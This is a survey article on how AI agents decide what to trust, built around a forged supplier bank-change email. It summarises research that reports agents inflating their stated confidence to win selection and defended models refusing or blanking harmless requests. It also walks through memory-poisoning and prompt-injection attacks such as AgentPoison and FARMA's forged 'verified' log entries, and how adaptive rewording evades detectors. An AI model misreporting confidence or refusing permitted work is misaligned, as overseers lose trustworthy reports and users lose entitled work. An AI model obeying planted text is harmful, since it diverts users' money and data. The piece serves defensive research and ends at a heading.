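# Provenance and trust signals in AI agent systems under adaptive attack

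## How agents come to trust what they read

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, answer mail and pay bills. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, including web pages, attachments, messages from strangers, the output of other programs, and its own notes from earlier sessions. Only some of this text should influence what the agent does next. Research on provenance and trust signals concerns how an agent system can identify that text, especially when someone is deliberately making this difficult. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what went into making it.

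Suppose a small company's agent handles both email and payments. It receives an email, apparently from a supplier, announcing a change of bank and giving a new account number. The agent makes a note of this. Three weeks later the owner asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the agent looks up its note and sends the money. The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, but it may also be a forgery, and a forgery can match a genuine email in every word except the account number.

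### One stream of text

The model only takes in text and puts out text. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, does everything else, including storing memory and executing tool calls. At each step the runtime assembles a context and passes it to the model. The context holds the developer's system instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and any memories that look relevant. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record what agents do, lists retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory operations and messages from other agents among the things that can shape a final answer.

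Everything an agent reads reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Unlike a conventional program, a language model doesn't keep code separate from data, so a sentence in an email enters the model the same way as a sentence from the developer. The runtime inserts markers to show where a tool result begins and ends, and training teaches models to heed them. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the model's architecture forces it to prioritize one passage over another.

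The common standard for connecting tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A developer wraps a service, such as a mailbox or an accounting system, in an MCP server. The runtime requests a list of the server's tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the expected arguments for each. It adds the descriptions to the context so that the model can choose a tool, then sends the model's call to the server and adds the result to the context. MCP standardises how this information is exchanged but does not guarantee that it is trustworthy. Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions, and anyone who has the company's email address can write part of what the mailbox tool returns.

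This makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions, without needing access to the model, the runtime or the user's keyboard.

### Notes that outlive the conversation

Many agents also keep a long-term memory. The agent writes entries and later consolidates them by rewriting, summarising or merging, so several notes about the supplier may become one line. When a new request comes in, the runtime or the model retrieves the entries that seem relevant, and the agent acts on them. By the time the owner asks for the payment, the supplier's email is no longer in the context, and what remains is a memory entry in the agent's own words.

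In memory poisoning, an attacker exploits this cycle by getting false or hostile content into the agent's long-term memory, so that the agent acts on it later. A single successful write can be enough. David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence specialist interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

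*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which outside text gets into an agent's memory. The last column of the table applies each channel to the supplier's email.

| Channel | What sets off the write | What decides the stored text | The supplier's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A direct request to remember something | The request itself | The email asks the agent to save the new account |
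| Standing policy | Any incoming text that seems to fit a rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement | The agent notes the account unasked |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary | The account number survives into the summary |
| Experience to procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | A payment routine now includes the new account |

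Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source contributed what once several share a context. Two more are in the prompts, where developers write vague rules about what to save and ask for summaries without telling the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. The remaining five are in the surrounding system. Once the agent decides to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is stored. All sources share one context. An outsider can trigger compaction by sending text of the right length. Nobody inspects newly created procedures, and agents that refine their own procedures treat each error-free run as confirmation of every step, including bad ones. So seven of the nine come from choices about prompts and software, which developers could change without waiting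 for a better model.

To measure the risk, the team built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Each case hides a payload in material the agent handles during an ordinary task. After the session, a separate language model checks whether the payload, or a paraphrase of it, has reached the memory store. The agent then receives a related request in a new session, to test whether the entry changes what it does.

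On average, the payload was written to memory in 34% of attempts on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. (The paper's term for this is attack success rate, though it counts entries written, not harm done.) Of the entries written, 17% on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES influenced the later session. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives the chance that an attempt both reaches memory and influences the later session, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

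The type of attack closest to the supplier's email is a plausible statement of fact that contains no command. OpenClaw stored such statements in only 8% of cases and HERMES in 64.5%, which works out to roughly 0.5% and 27% for the full chain. Detectors built for prompt injection often miss attacks of this type. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried, a 70-billion-parameter model used as a guard, flagged 84% of the attacks with telltale patterns such as explicit commands, but 42.5% of those without.

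These results cover only one model. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch the text through a tool, and many deployed agents get no such warning, so it is hard to say whether the real rates would be higher or lower.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka et al., 2026) tested more capable models with a more carefully prepared attack. The attacker controls one document that the user opens, cannot access the model's internals or memory, and wants the assistant to store a false memory about the user. The test set pairs 700 documents with false memories, 500 meant to change what the assistant says and 200 meant to change how it uses tools. To find one wording that would work across documents, the researchers had a language model propose candidates and criticise the failures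 over many rounds of testing on a small stand-in model. They then tested the best wording on six models current in spring 2026. The table gives the range of results across those models.

| Stage | False memory aimed at what the assistant says | False memory aimed at what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Written, when the model manages its own memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Written, when a separate program manages memory | 14–86% | 5.5–82.5% |
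| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Used once retrieved, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All stages together, related request | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| All stages together, unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The paper's headline figure of 60–89% covers only the use of memories after retrieval, so it is not the chance that an entire attack succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest to poison, accepting 6.5% of the action-related memories when it managed its own memory. Yet once such a memory was in its context, it acted on it in 60% of related tasks, so a model can reject most poisoned content from outside sources and still rely on what is in its own memory.

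How closely a planted memory relates to the request also matters a great deal. The memory usually has no effect until someone raises its subject, as the owner does when asking the agent to pay the supplier.

The team also tested attacks that had worked in the laboratory on the public websites. Of the 25 tried on each site, 24 planted the memory in ChatGPT, 24 in Claude and 22 in Kimi. Because these attacks were already known to work, the results confirm that the laboratory set-up resembles the products, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed. Some of the simulated memory systems rely on leaked or reconstructed prompts, and a language model did the scoring, which agreed substantially but imperfectly with human judgments.

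### Who can write the signal, and what does it prove?

A trust signal is anything a system uses to decide how far to rely on a piece of text. The trust signals in the supplier's email include the sender's name, a familiar tone, a correct invoice number, and a line stating that the finance director has approved the change. Once the agent has made its note, the information's presence in the agent's own memory becomes another trust signal.

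These signals differ in who can write them and what they prove. Tone and claims of approval are self-generated signals, meaning that the agent or the text it reads can produce them. A forger can write them as well as a genuine sender can. The agent's own confidence is also self-generated. If the agent adds "verified" to its notes because a forged email sounded official, the forger has in effect written that word too.

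A trust anchor is a signal produced and checked where the attacker cannot write. Suppose the runtime, which fetched the email, labels the note as coming from an outside sender and stores the label in a field the model cannot edit. No wording in the email can change that label. However, the label shows only that the text arrived by email from outside, not whether the account belongs to the supplier.

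The difference between the two kinds of signal may not show up in a test against static attacks, which the attacker fixes in advance without regard to the defence. Many forged emails are clumsy, and a filter that looks for clumsiness will catch them. An adaptive attacker designs or optimises the attack with knowledge of the defence. In *Hidden in Memory*, one hardened prompt held the write rate on the model Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2% against the original attack, but the rate was 64.6% against a version tuned with that defence in place.

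Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". The principle suggests testing a trust signal by assuming the attacker knows the rule and asking what else they need to satisfy it. If an agent trusts messages that sound like the supplier, the attacker needs nothing else, but if it trusts account numbers that the owner typed in, the attacker still needs access to the owner's keyboard or login.

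### Three ideas from older systems

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The write succeeded because the compiler used its own permission, even though the user who chose the file had no right to change it.

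Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. Checking for suspicious file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users can then direct the compiler's output only to files they already have permission to write to. The paying agent is the same kind of deputy, since it uses its owner's authority to send money to the account number in the email.

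Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, assigns an integrity level to every program and piece of data. In the version that matters most for agents, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and no program may modify anything above its own level. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to agents by barring a model that has read untrusted data from authorising high-integrity actions, and it requires a mechanism outside the model to enforce the restriction. Because levels only fall, an agent that reads untrusted email cannot pay anyone until the runtime restarts it. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that carry state from one request to the next, combines Biba's rule with its secrecy counterpart, which prevents sensitive data from flowing to unauthorised recipients.

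Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the arithmetic in 1976. Each piece of data belongs to a security class, and a relation → states which classes may flow into which. An operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from several inputs:

class of f(a, b) = class of a ⊕ class of b

The system may store the result in a place c only if data may flow from the combined class of the inputs to the class of c. With two integrity classes, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), data may flow from T to U but not back, and combining classes gives T ⊕ T = T, T ⊕ U = U and U ⊕ U = U. A derived item therefore takes the lowest trust of its inputs.

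The function f does not appear on the right-hand side of Denning's equation, so the output gets the same label whether f copies, translates or summarises. The rule therefore works even when f is a language model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. A note that the agent composes from the owner's instructions and the supplier's email is untrusted, however the agent words it. Security engineers use the term taint for a label that marks data as untrusted and passes to everything derived from it. In one test in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a false fact routed through a trusted tool fooled the agent every time without taint tracking and never with it.

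Denning also noticed that information can flow without anyone copying it. If a program sets b to zero only when a is zero, then b reveals something about a, even on a run where the assignment never happens. An agent has the same problem when an email contributes no text to a payment but determines whether the agent makes it. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, works with a rule broad enough to cover this case, which permits an action only if the model's decision to take it depends only on inputs from trusted sources. Such a rule naturally belongs in a gate, a runtime check that allows or refuses an action regardless of the model's output. Gates matter most for consequential actions, those with an outside effect, such as paying, sending data or changing a setting.

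### Four views of the supplier's email

Researchers disagree about which safeguard has to hold when the others fail, and four views have taken shape.

One way to decide whether to trust a supplier's message is to judge its content. A good enough detector, or a second model given the supplier's history, should flag a suspicious message, as an experienced bookkeeper would.

Another approach is to train the model to respect source labels. The runtime labels the email as outside material, and the model learns to treat anything with that label as information to weigh, never as an order.

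One approach is to enforce provenance outside the model, so that a payment does not depend on the model's judgement. The runtime keeps a label recording where each account number came from, and a gate blocks payment to any number whose only source is an email, however convincing the model found it.

The fourth view is that someone should check what happened, because a message from an authentic source can still be false. A thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send mail from its real address, and an honest clerk can mistype a digit. On this view, someone has to confirm the new account through a separate route, such as a call to the number the company already had on file, and then find out whether the supplier received the money.

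## The view that trust can be read from content and past behaviour

Many researchers think an agent should judge text by its content and its writer's past behaviour. An experienced bookkeeper judges a supplier's messages this way, knowing how the supplier usually writes, whether an invoice is due and whether the supplier has changed banks before.

Judging trust from content and past behaviour has several advantages. A filter that does this sits between the memory store and the model, so a company can add it to an agent it already runs. It also works on old notes that nobody labelled at the time, for which a provenance system has no record. And when a thief sends an email from a supplier's own mailbox, only the content or a change in the sender's behaviour could reveal the fraud.

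An agent that refuses to learn from outside text is also of little use. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) argue in *CAPTURE*, a study of assistants that remember their users' preferences, that an agent which rejects every contradiction of its memory stops adapting to its user after the first month. Judging memories helps even when nobody is attacking. The system in *MemGuard* (2026) stores each remembered experience with a verifier's verdict on it and a history of its use. It beat the strongest earlier system in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

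### Scoring entries one by one

The simplest approach runs each memory entry through a detector before the agent uses it. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried three detectors. One was a language model told to remove anything manipulative, and another was a small classifier trained on safe and harmful prompts. The third rejected entries whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, stood out from the rest.

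These detectors were tested against AgentPoison, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory for it to retrieve when a request contains a trigger. The agent worked with electronic health records, and without a defence the attack succeeded every time. With the language-model auditor, it still succeeded every time in three of four set-ups and 72% of the time in the fourth. Neither of the other detectors brought the attack's success rate below 91%. In one set-up, the classifier also cut the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests from 83% to 19%.

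The auditors were GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But many poisoned entries are harmless on their own. For example, a note to deal with urgent emails first is sensible advice until a phishing email arrives. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) found that a judge examining entries one at a time flagged 31% of the poisoned ones with Llama 3.1 70B and none with Mistral 7B. A metadata check for overlapping writers, bursts of writing and similar contexts caught at least 93%. It worked because the attacks were coordinated. An attacker who needs only one entry, or who can spread entries over several accounts and weeks, controls much of that metadata too.

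In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) score a stored note by the risk it poses to the agent's current task. Their example is a note that equates routine cleanup with emptying the whole workspace, which does damage when a user asks the agent to delete only temporary files. To train the detector, they restore the same saved state twice and run the agent once with the original note and once with a copy whose directive passages they have neutralised. They label the note an attack risk if the attack succeeds only with the original, and a task-failure risk if the legitimate task succeeds only with the neutralised copy. A neural network learns to predict both labels from the note, its history and the current task. If either predicted risk is high when the agent retrieves a note, a language model rewrites the note and the network scores it again.

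These labels are based on what the notes did, which is more reliable than judging whether they look suspicious. At run time, though, the network still has to make predictions about text that an attacker may have written.

### Spotting forged records of the agent's own reasoning

Many agents log their own decisions so that they don't have to repeat work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARMA, an attack on these logs. The attacker, who can write to the agent's memory, adds three entries stating in neutral language that certain checks are already complete. Over ten rounds, the attacker adds further entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent. In the paying agent's case, the log would record that someone had already confirmed the supplier's new account. None of the entries contains an instruction to skip anything. The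 attacker also sets each entry's source field to "agent" and its trust label to "verified", so a check that relies on those fields lets the entry through.

The SENTINEL defence first applies four simple filters, based on banned words, declared source, taint and suspicious patterns. A component called the Reasoning Guard then computes five signals, each between 0 and 1.

| Signal | What raises it | What the attacker can write |
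|---|---|---|
| s₁, provenance anomaly | Text that reads like the agent's own log but comes from an external or unknown source | The text and, in FARMA, the source field |
| s₂, self-reference mismatch | A claim of more earlier runs than the store contains | The claim, and extra entries to back it up |
| s₃, pattern density | Three or more stock phrases typical of forged logs | All of it |
| s₄, implausible claim | A perfect record over a large number of runs | All of it |
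| s₅, structure | An opening typical of forged logs | All of it |

The guard gives each signal a weight of 0.2 and rejects any entry that scores above 0.5:

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

FARMA's initial entries set off the last three signals. If s₄ and s₅ are both 1 and an entry contains four stock phrases, s₃ is 0.75, the score is 0.2 × (0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.55, and the guard rejects the entry. With three stock phrases, s₃ is 0.5, the score is exactly 0.50, and the guard accepts it.

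In 50 trials per setting, FARMA succeeded every time against an undefended health-records agent on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. SENTINEL cut this to zero on all three, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 7%. It also cut FARMA's success rate from 52% to 6% against a question-answering agent and from 48% to zero against a shopping agent. Those two agents could see competing evidence when deciding, which probably explains their lower starting rates. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 legitimate entries. Removing its Reasoning Guard returned FARMA's success rate on the health-records agent to 100%, while removing any other single layer made no difference.

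These results are strong, but Karamchandani and colleagues derived the stock phrases from FARMA's own templates, so the guard was tested on the forgeries it was built to recognise. They report that it gave no significant protection once an attacker reworded the entries to avoid its patterns.

### Comparing memories with one another

Wei and colleagues designed A-MemGuard to catch memory entries that look fine in isolation. It acts when the agent retrieves memories, the stage where defences are most concentrated, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

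1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four by default.
2. The model works out separately where each memory would lead, and reduces the reasoning to a chain of entities and relations.
3. A judge model reads all the chains and writes a consensus plan.
4. The judge compares each chain with the plan, and A-MemGuard drops the memories whose chains disagree.
5. A-MemGuard stores the rejected chains as "lessons". If the agent's final plan resembles one of them, the agent has to reconsider.

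Suppose the paying agent retrieves three notes of past payments to the supplier's old account and one planted note with a new account. The chains from the first three notes end at the old account, so A-MemGuard drops the fourth. But it would probably also drop a genuine note of a new account if the supplier had changed banks.

In the health-records test, A-MemGuard cut the attack's success at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less, which is the basis for the paper's headline reduction of over 95%. End to end, the attack still succeeded 36% of the time in two set-ups, 13% in a third and 6% in the fourth. Another attack uses ordinary-looking queries to get bad examples into memory, and A-MemGuard cut its success from about 67% to 26% on one model and from 66% to 23% on the other. Retrieving eight memories instead of four cut end-to-end success from 36% to 4% in one health-records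 set-up, because outliers are easier to spot in a larger group.

All of this assumes that honest memories outnumber planted ones, as Wei and colleagues say. But an attacker who can write memories can also write enough of them to form the majority. FARMA does this by adding extra entries, and it succeeded in all 50 trials against A-MemGuard on each of the three models running the health-records agent. A lone record is also a problem, because there is nothing to compare it with. The version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check in that case. A new supplier's bank details, for example, will often be the only such record the agent has.

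### Scoring the writer

Another option is to keep score of whoever writes the entries. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory store that several agents share on one computer, with a trust score for each agent. The score comes from the Beta distribution, a standard tool for estimating a rate from counts of good and bad outcomes:

trust = α / (α + β)

Good conduct, such as consistent writes, raises α. Contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity raise β. A new agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives it a trust score of 0.67. The store blocks writes and deletions from any agent whose score is below 0.3.

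If every act had a weight of one, ten good acts would raise a new agent's trust score to 12/13, or 0.92. Ten bad acts after that would lower the score to 12/23, or 0.52, and the store would block the agent only after its twenty-eighth bad act.

Bhardwaj tested the score on simulated agents that each performed 200 operations. An agent that was hostile throughout ended at 0.048, compared with 0.946 for the honest agents. A "sleeper" that behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for the next 100 fell from 0.902 to 0.249, a drop of 72%. If every act counted equally, the sleeper's scores would have been 0.99 and then 0.50, so the version tested evidently gives bad acts several times the weight of good ones. The exact weights are unclear because the paper also describes a different, additive rule that starts every agent at 1.0. If the weights were constant, the reported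 scores imply that the sleeper would have made about 75 of its 100 hostile writes before the store blocked it.

The supplier fraud needs only one false entry. The attacker can build up a good record by behaving well, and a plausible lie that contradicts nothing in memory may not lower the attacker's trust score at all. The score is also attached to the agent that wrote the entry, so when an honest agent records the contents of a forged email, the forged account number benefits from that agent's good record.

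### Inferring whether a change is genuine

Hossain and colleagues start from a harder case, in which an assistant has stored its user's preference for detailed explanations, and some weeks later a sentence appears in its context stating that the user now wants short ones. The user may have changed jobs, may want brevity only in one setting, or may be being sarcastic. An attacker may also have planted the sentence in a document.

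A fixed rule might look at how recently something confirmed the old preference and which channel the new statement came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only those two features:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much planted claims still differ from genuine changes on those features when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. If δ is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so a rule that wrongly rejects 30% of genuine changes accepts at least half of the planted claims.

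CAPTURE treats authenticity as a hidden variable and estimates it from the whole interaction history. A learned model updates a running estimate of the user's state, accounting for the time between messages, and chooses among six actions. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to a particular context, replace it, quarantine the new claim or ask the user. It asks when its probabilities are spread too evenly across the actions, with at most one question per twelve interactions. A quarantined claim can't influence replies, and it expires after about two weeks unless something corroborates it.

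The team tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated conversations with 96 users.

| Method | Fixed attacks that succeed | Outside testers' attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | 50.4% | not tested | 85.7% |
| Accept only what arrives on the user's channel | 20.0% | 26.3% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| Simpler learned model, same training labels | 15.9% | 22.5% | 27.9% | 82.1% |
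| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 18.3% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

CAPTURE's advantage over the channel filter comes mainly from cases where the user pastes in text the attacker wrote. This text is labelled "user", and the filter lets through 43.6% of attacks, against 17.5% for CAPTURE. On injections that arrive directly from outside, the filter does slightly better, at 4.8% against 7.0%. CAPTURE also uses provenance as an input, and removing that input raises poisoning by 14 points. The simpler learned model achieves most of CAPTURE's improvement, which suggests that much of it comes from the labelled training data.

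The adaptive attacker has CAPTURE's released weights and searches 32 paraphrases of each claim for the one most likely to get through. This more than doubles the attack's success rate, and the remaining difference between CAPTURE and the channel filter is within the noise. Hossain and colleagues say that "adaptive attack remains open". CAPTURE still follows more of the genuine changes than the filter does, which matters a lot for a personal assistant but less for an agent deciding where to send money.

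The attacker in these tests can write the claim and influence when and how it arrives, but can't answer the clarifying question. Asking is also mathematically better than using a cleverer rule, because an answer gives the agent new information, while a rule only reworks what the agent already has. The benefit depends on questions placing little burden on users and on users answering them accurately.

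### What agents tell one another

Agents that work together also send each other trust signals, and a common one is stated confidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes systems that use it to weight each agent's claims and others that use it to decide whether the agents should debate at all. Even without an attacker, stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent is right. In the debates studied in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 10.49 points when the agents were wrong and by 5.54 when they were right, and agents with wrong answers ended up close to 90% confident.

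Reported confidence is even less reliable when it brings a reward. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held each agent's answer and evidence fixed and told it that reported confidence would decide whose work was selected. Reports rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Penalising inaccurate reports reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. An agent just below the cutoff needs to exaggerate by only a small amount d, and the penalty grows with d², so the agent gains by exaggerating whenever the benefit of selection is larger than the penalty.

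The proposed remedy cancels the benefit of selection, charges agents for displacing others and checks a random sample of outcomes. With a tool that showed agents the payoff of each possible report, only 0.8% crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3% under the accuracy penalty alone. But the scheme has to account for everything an agent gains by being selected, and the platform has no record of a thief's profit from a diverted payment.

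*EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) ignores stated confidence and votes when agents share a memory. For one common type of memory, it measures how much a new entry would change the results of searches the other agents are already making. Performance stayed close to normal with up to half the agents hostile.

Reputation draws on a longer history. The ERC-8004 standard, for instance, provides a registry for feedback on agents. In the system of Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, each agent starts with a credibility of 0.5, and after every question the system updates it:

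new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

A separate model grades the answers, so agents can't simply award themselves credibility. With a learning rate of 0.2, an agent responsible for half of a completely wrong answer (a reward of −1) has its credibility score cut from 0.5 to 0.45. In teams with three hostile agents out of five, using these scores raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5% with one model.

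However, hostile agents can earn a good record honestly and then exploit it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three hostile agents with excellent records who submit the same wrong answer while seven others submit the right one. If each hostile agent carries a weight of 0.9 and each honest one 0.3, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1. MiniRep therefore also judges the current answer and caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. Under attack, it reached 62% accuracy on competition mathematics, against 54% for the best alternative. It needs a reliable registry of which agents share a model, because otherwise an attacker could pass off many copies of one agent as independent agents.

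An agent can also tell another that it has already verified something. Agents give weight to such claims because repeating every check would remove much of the benefit of sharing work or keeping a memory. FARMA's forged entries exploit this reliance on earlier work. In ordinary tasks with no attack, the health-records agent in Karamchandani and colleagues' study retrieved records of earlier reasoning 98% of the time and used them 63% of the time.

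## The view that models can learn to respect source labels

Researchers who favour source labels want models to keep using outside text, but cautiously. For example, the supplier's email might ask the company to quote the invoice number with its payment and also give a new account number. A model that takes the source into account can follow the harmless request and check the account number with the owner. A rule barring the email from influencing payments would block the harmless request along with the new account number.

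In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a model that never followed instructions from less trusted text would resist prompt injection but would also stop doing much of what people want from it. One of their examples is a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars. It should comply if a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the customer tells it to ignore the developer and sell a car for a dollar. Both instructions come from the same person, so the model has to judge whether each one fits what the developer wanted.

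### Marking outside text

The simplest methods change only the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three of them on GPT models from 2023 and earlier in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the runtime marks the outside text, and the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text. The test set was 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed in 50–60% of cases.

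| Method | What the runtime does to the text | Attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after it | About half the undefended rate | An attacker who knows the symbols can write them |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a marker character | 3.1% when summarising, 8% when answering questions | Attack text without spaces carries no marker |
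| Encoding | Converts it into a code such as base64 | 0% when summarising, 1.8% when answering questions | Weaker models misread the text |

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting for the reason in the table. For datamarking, they suggest inserting the markers at random places and generating a new random marker for every request. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. This makes the marker hard to forge, but the defense still depends on the model responding to it correctly.

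Hines and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for why the markers help. Google's tests on its Gemini models, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), suggest one. Google inserted markers into emails every eight characters and found that they worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to read it as an instruction. If that explanation is right, much of the protection comes from garbling the attack, and the model may have learned little about whose text it is reading.

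Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the callers' voices. People who could imitate the tones made long-distance calls for free. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate network, but current language models have no separate channel for instructions.

### Training models to rank their sources

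Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, ranked the parts of a model's context by privilege. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and finally the results of tools. They used two kinds of training example to teach the ranking:

- **Instructions that agree.** They split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
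- **Instructions that conflict.** They trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than a web browser. Explaining the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, worked much less well. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two tests that used requests resembling attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working, but OpenAI adopted the method for GPT-4o mini.

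This first version was less flexible than the argument for it. The model learned to weigh a user's instructions against the developer's, but it was trained to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results, so it would also have ignored the supplier's request to quote an invoice number.

Sizhe Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), mostly at Berkeley, developed a version with two levels, instructions and data. In *StruQ*, reserved tokens separate the two. A filter removes those tokens from the data, repeating until none are left, so an attacker can't use them. The team then fine-tuned models on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data, where the correct answer ignores the extra instruction. Some of the hidden instructions follow a fake answer to the original question, a trick attackers use to make a model treat its task as finished.

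StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less on two models with 7 billion parameters. Attacks that used the model's own gradients to search for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought that the training objective was part of the problem. StruQ rewards the model for giving the right answer, but never shows it the answer the attacker wants. Let x be an input with an injected instruction, g the answer to the real instruction and b the answer to the injected one. The two systems minimise these losses:

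StruQ: −log p(g | x)

SecAlign: −log σ(β × [log(p(g | x) / p₀(g | x)) − log(p(b | x) / p₀(b | x))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. SecAlign's loss falls when g becomes more likely relative to b, so the model learns to avoid the attacker's answer as well as to give the correct one. Hand-written attacks against SecAlign failed every time, and optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases.

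Larger tests then showed that models trained with SecAlign had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, because its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. In an agent's context, the last instruction is often the user's request. In an example from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the defended model returns an empty reply.

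The remedy was to put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. With Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, from 15.5% to 84.5%. The undefended model completed 59.8%. The attack success rate was 1.9%, against 14.7% without the defence. When injections always came last, the attack success rate was 0%, but the model also failed most of its tasks. So a model can do very well on a security test by learning where attacks usually appear, while learning little about source labels.

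*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats it as a lattice, with a rule like Biba's that lower-ranked text must not override higher-ranked text. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents an attack that uses knowledge of a model's architecture to break defences that rely on fine-tuning.

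### Labels on facts and memories

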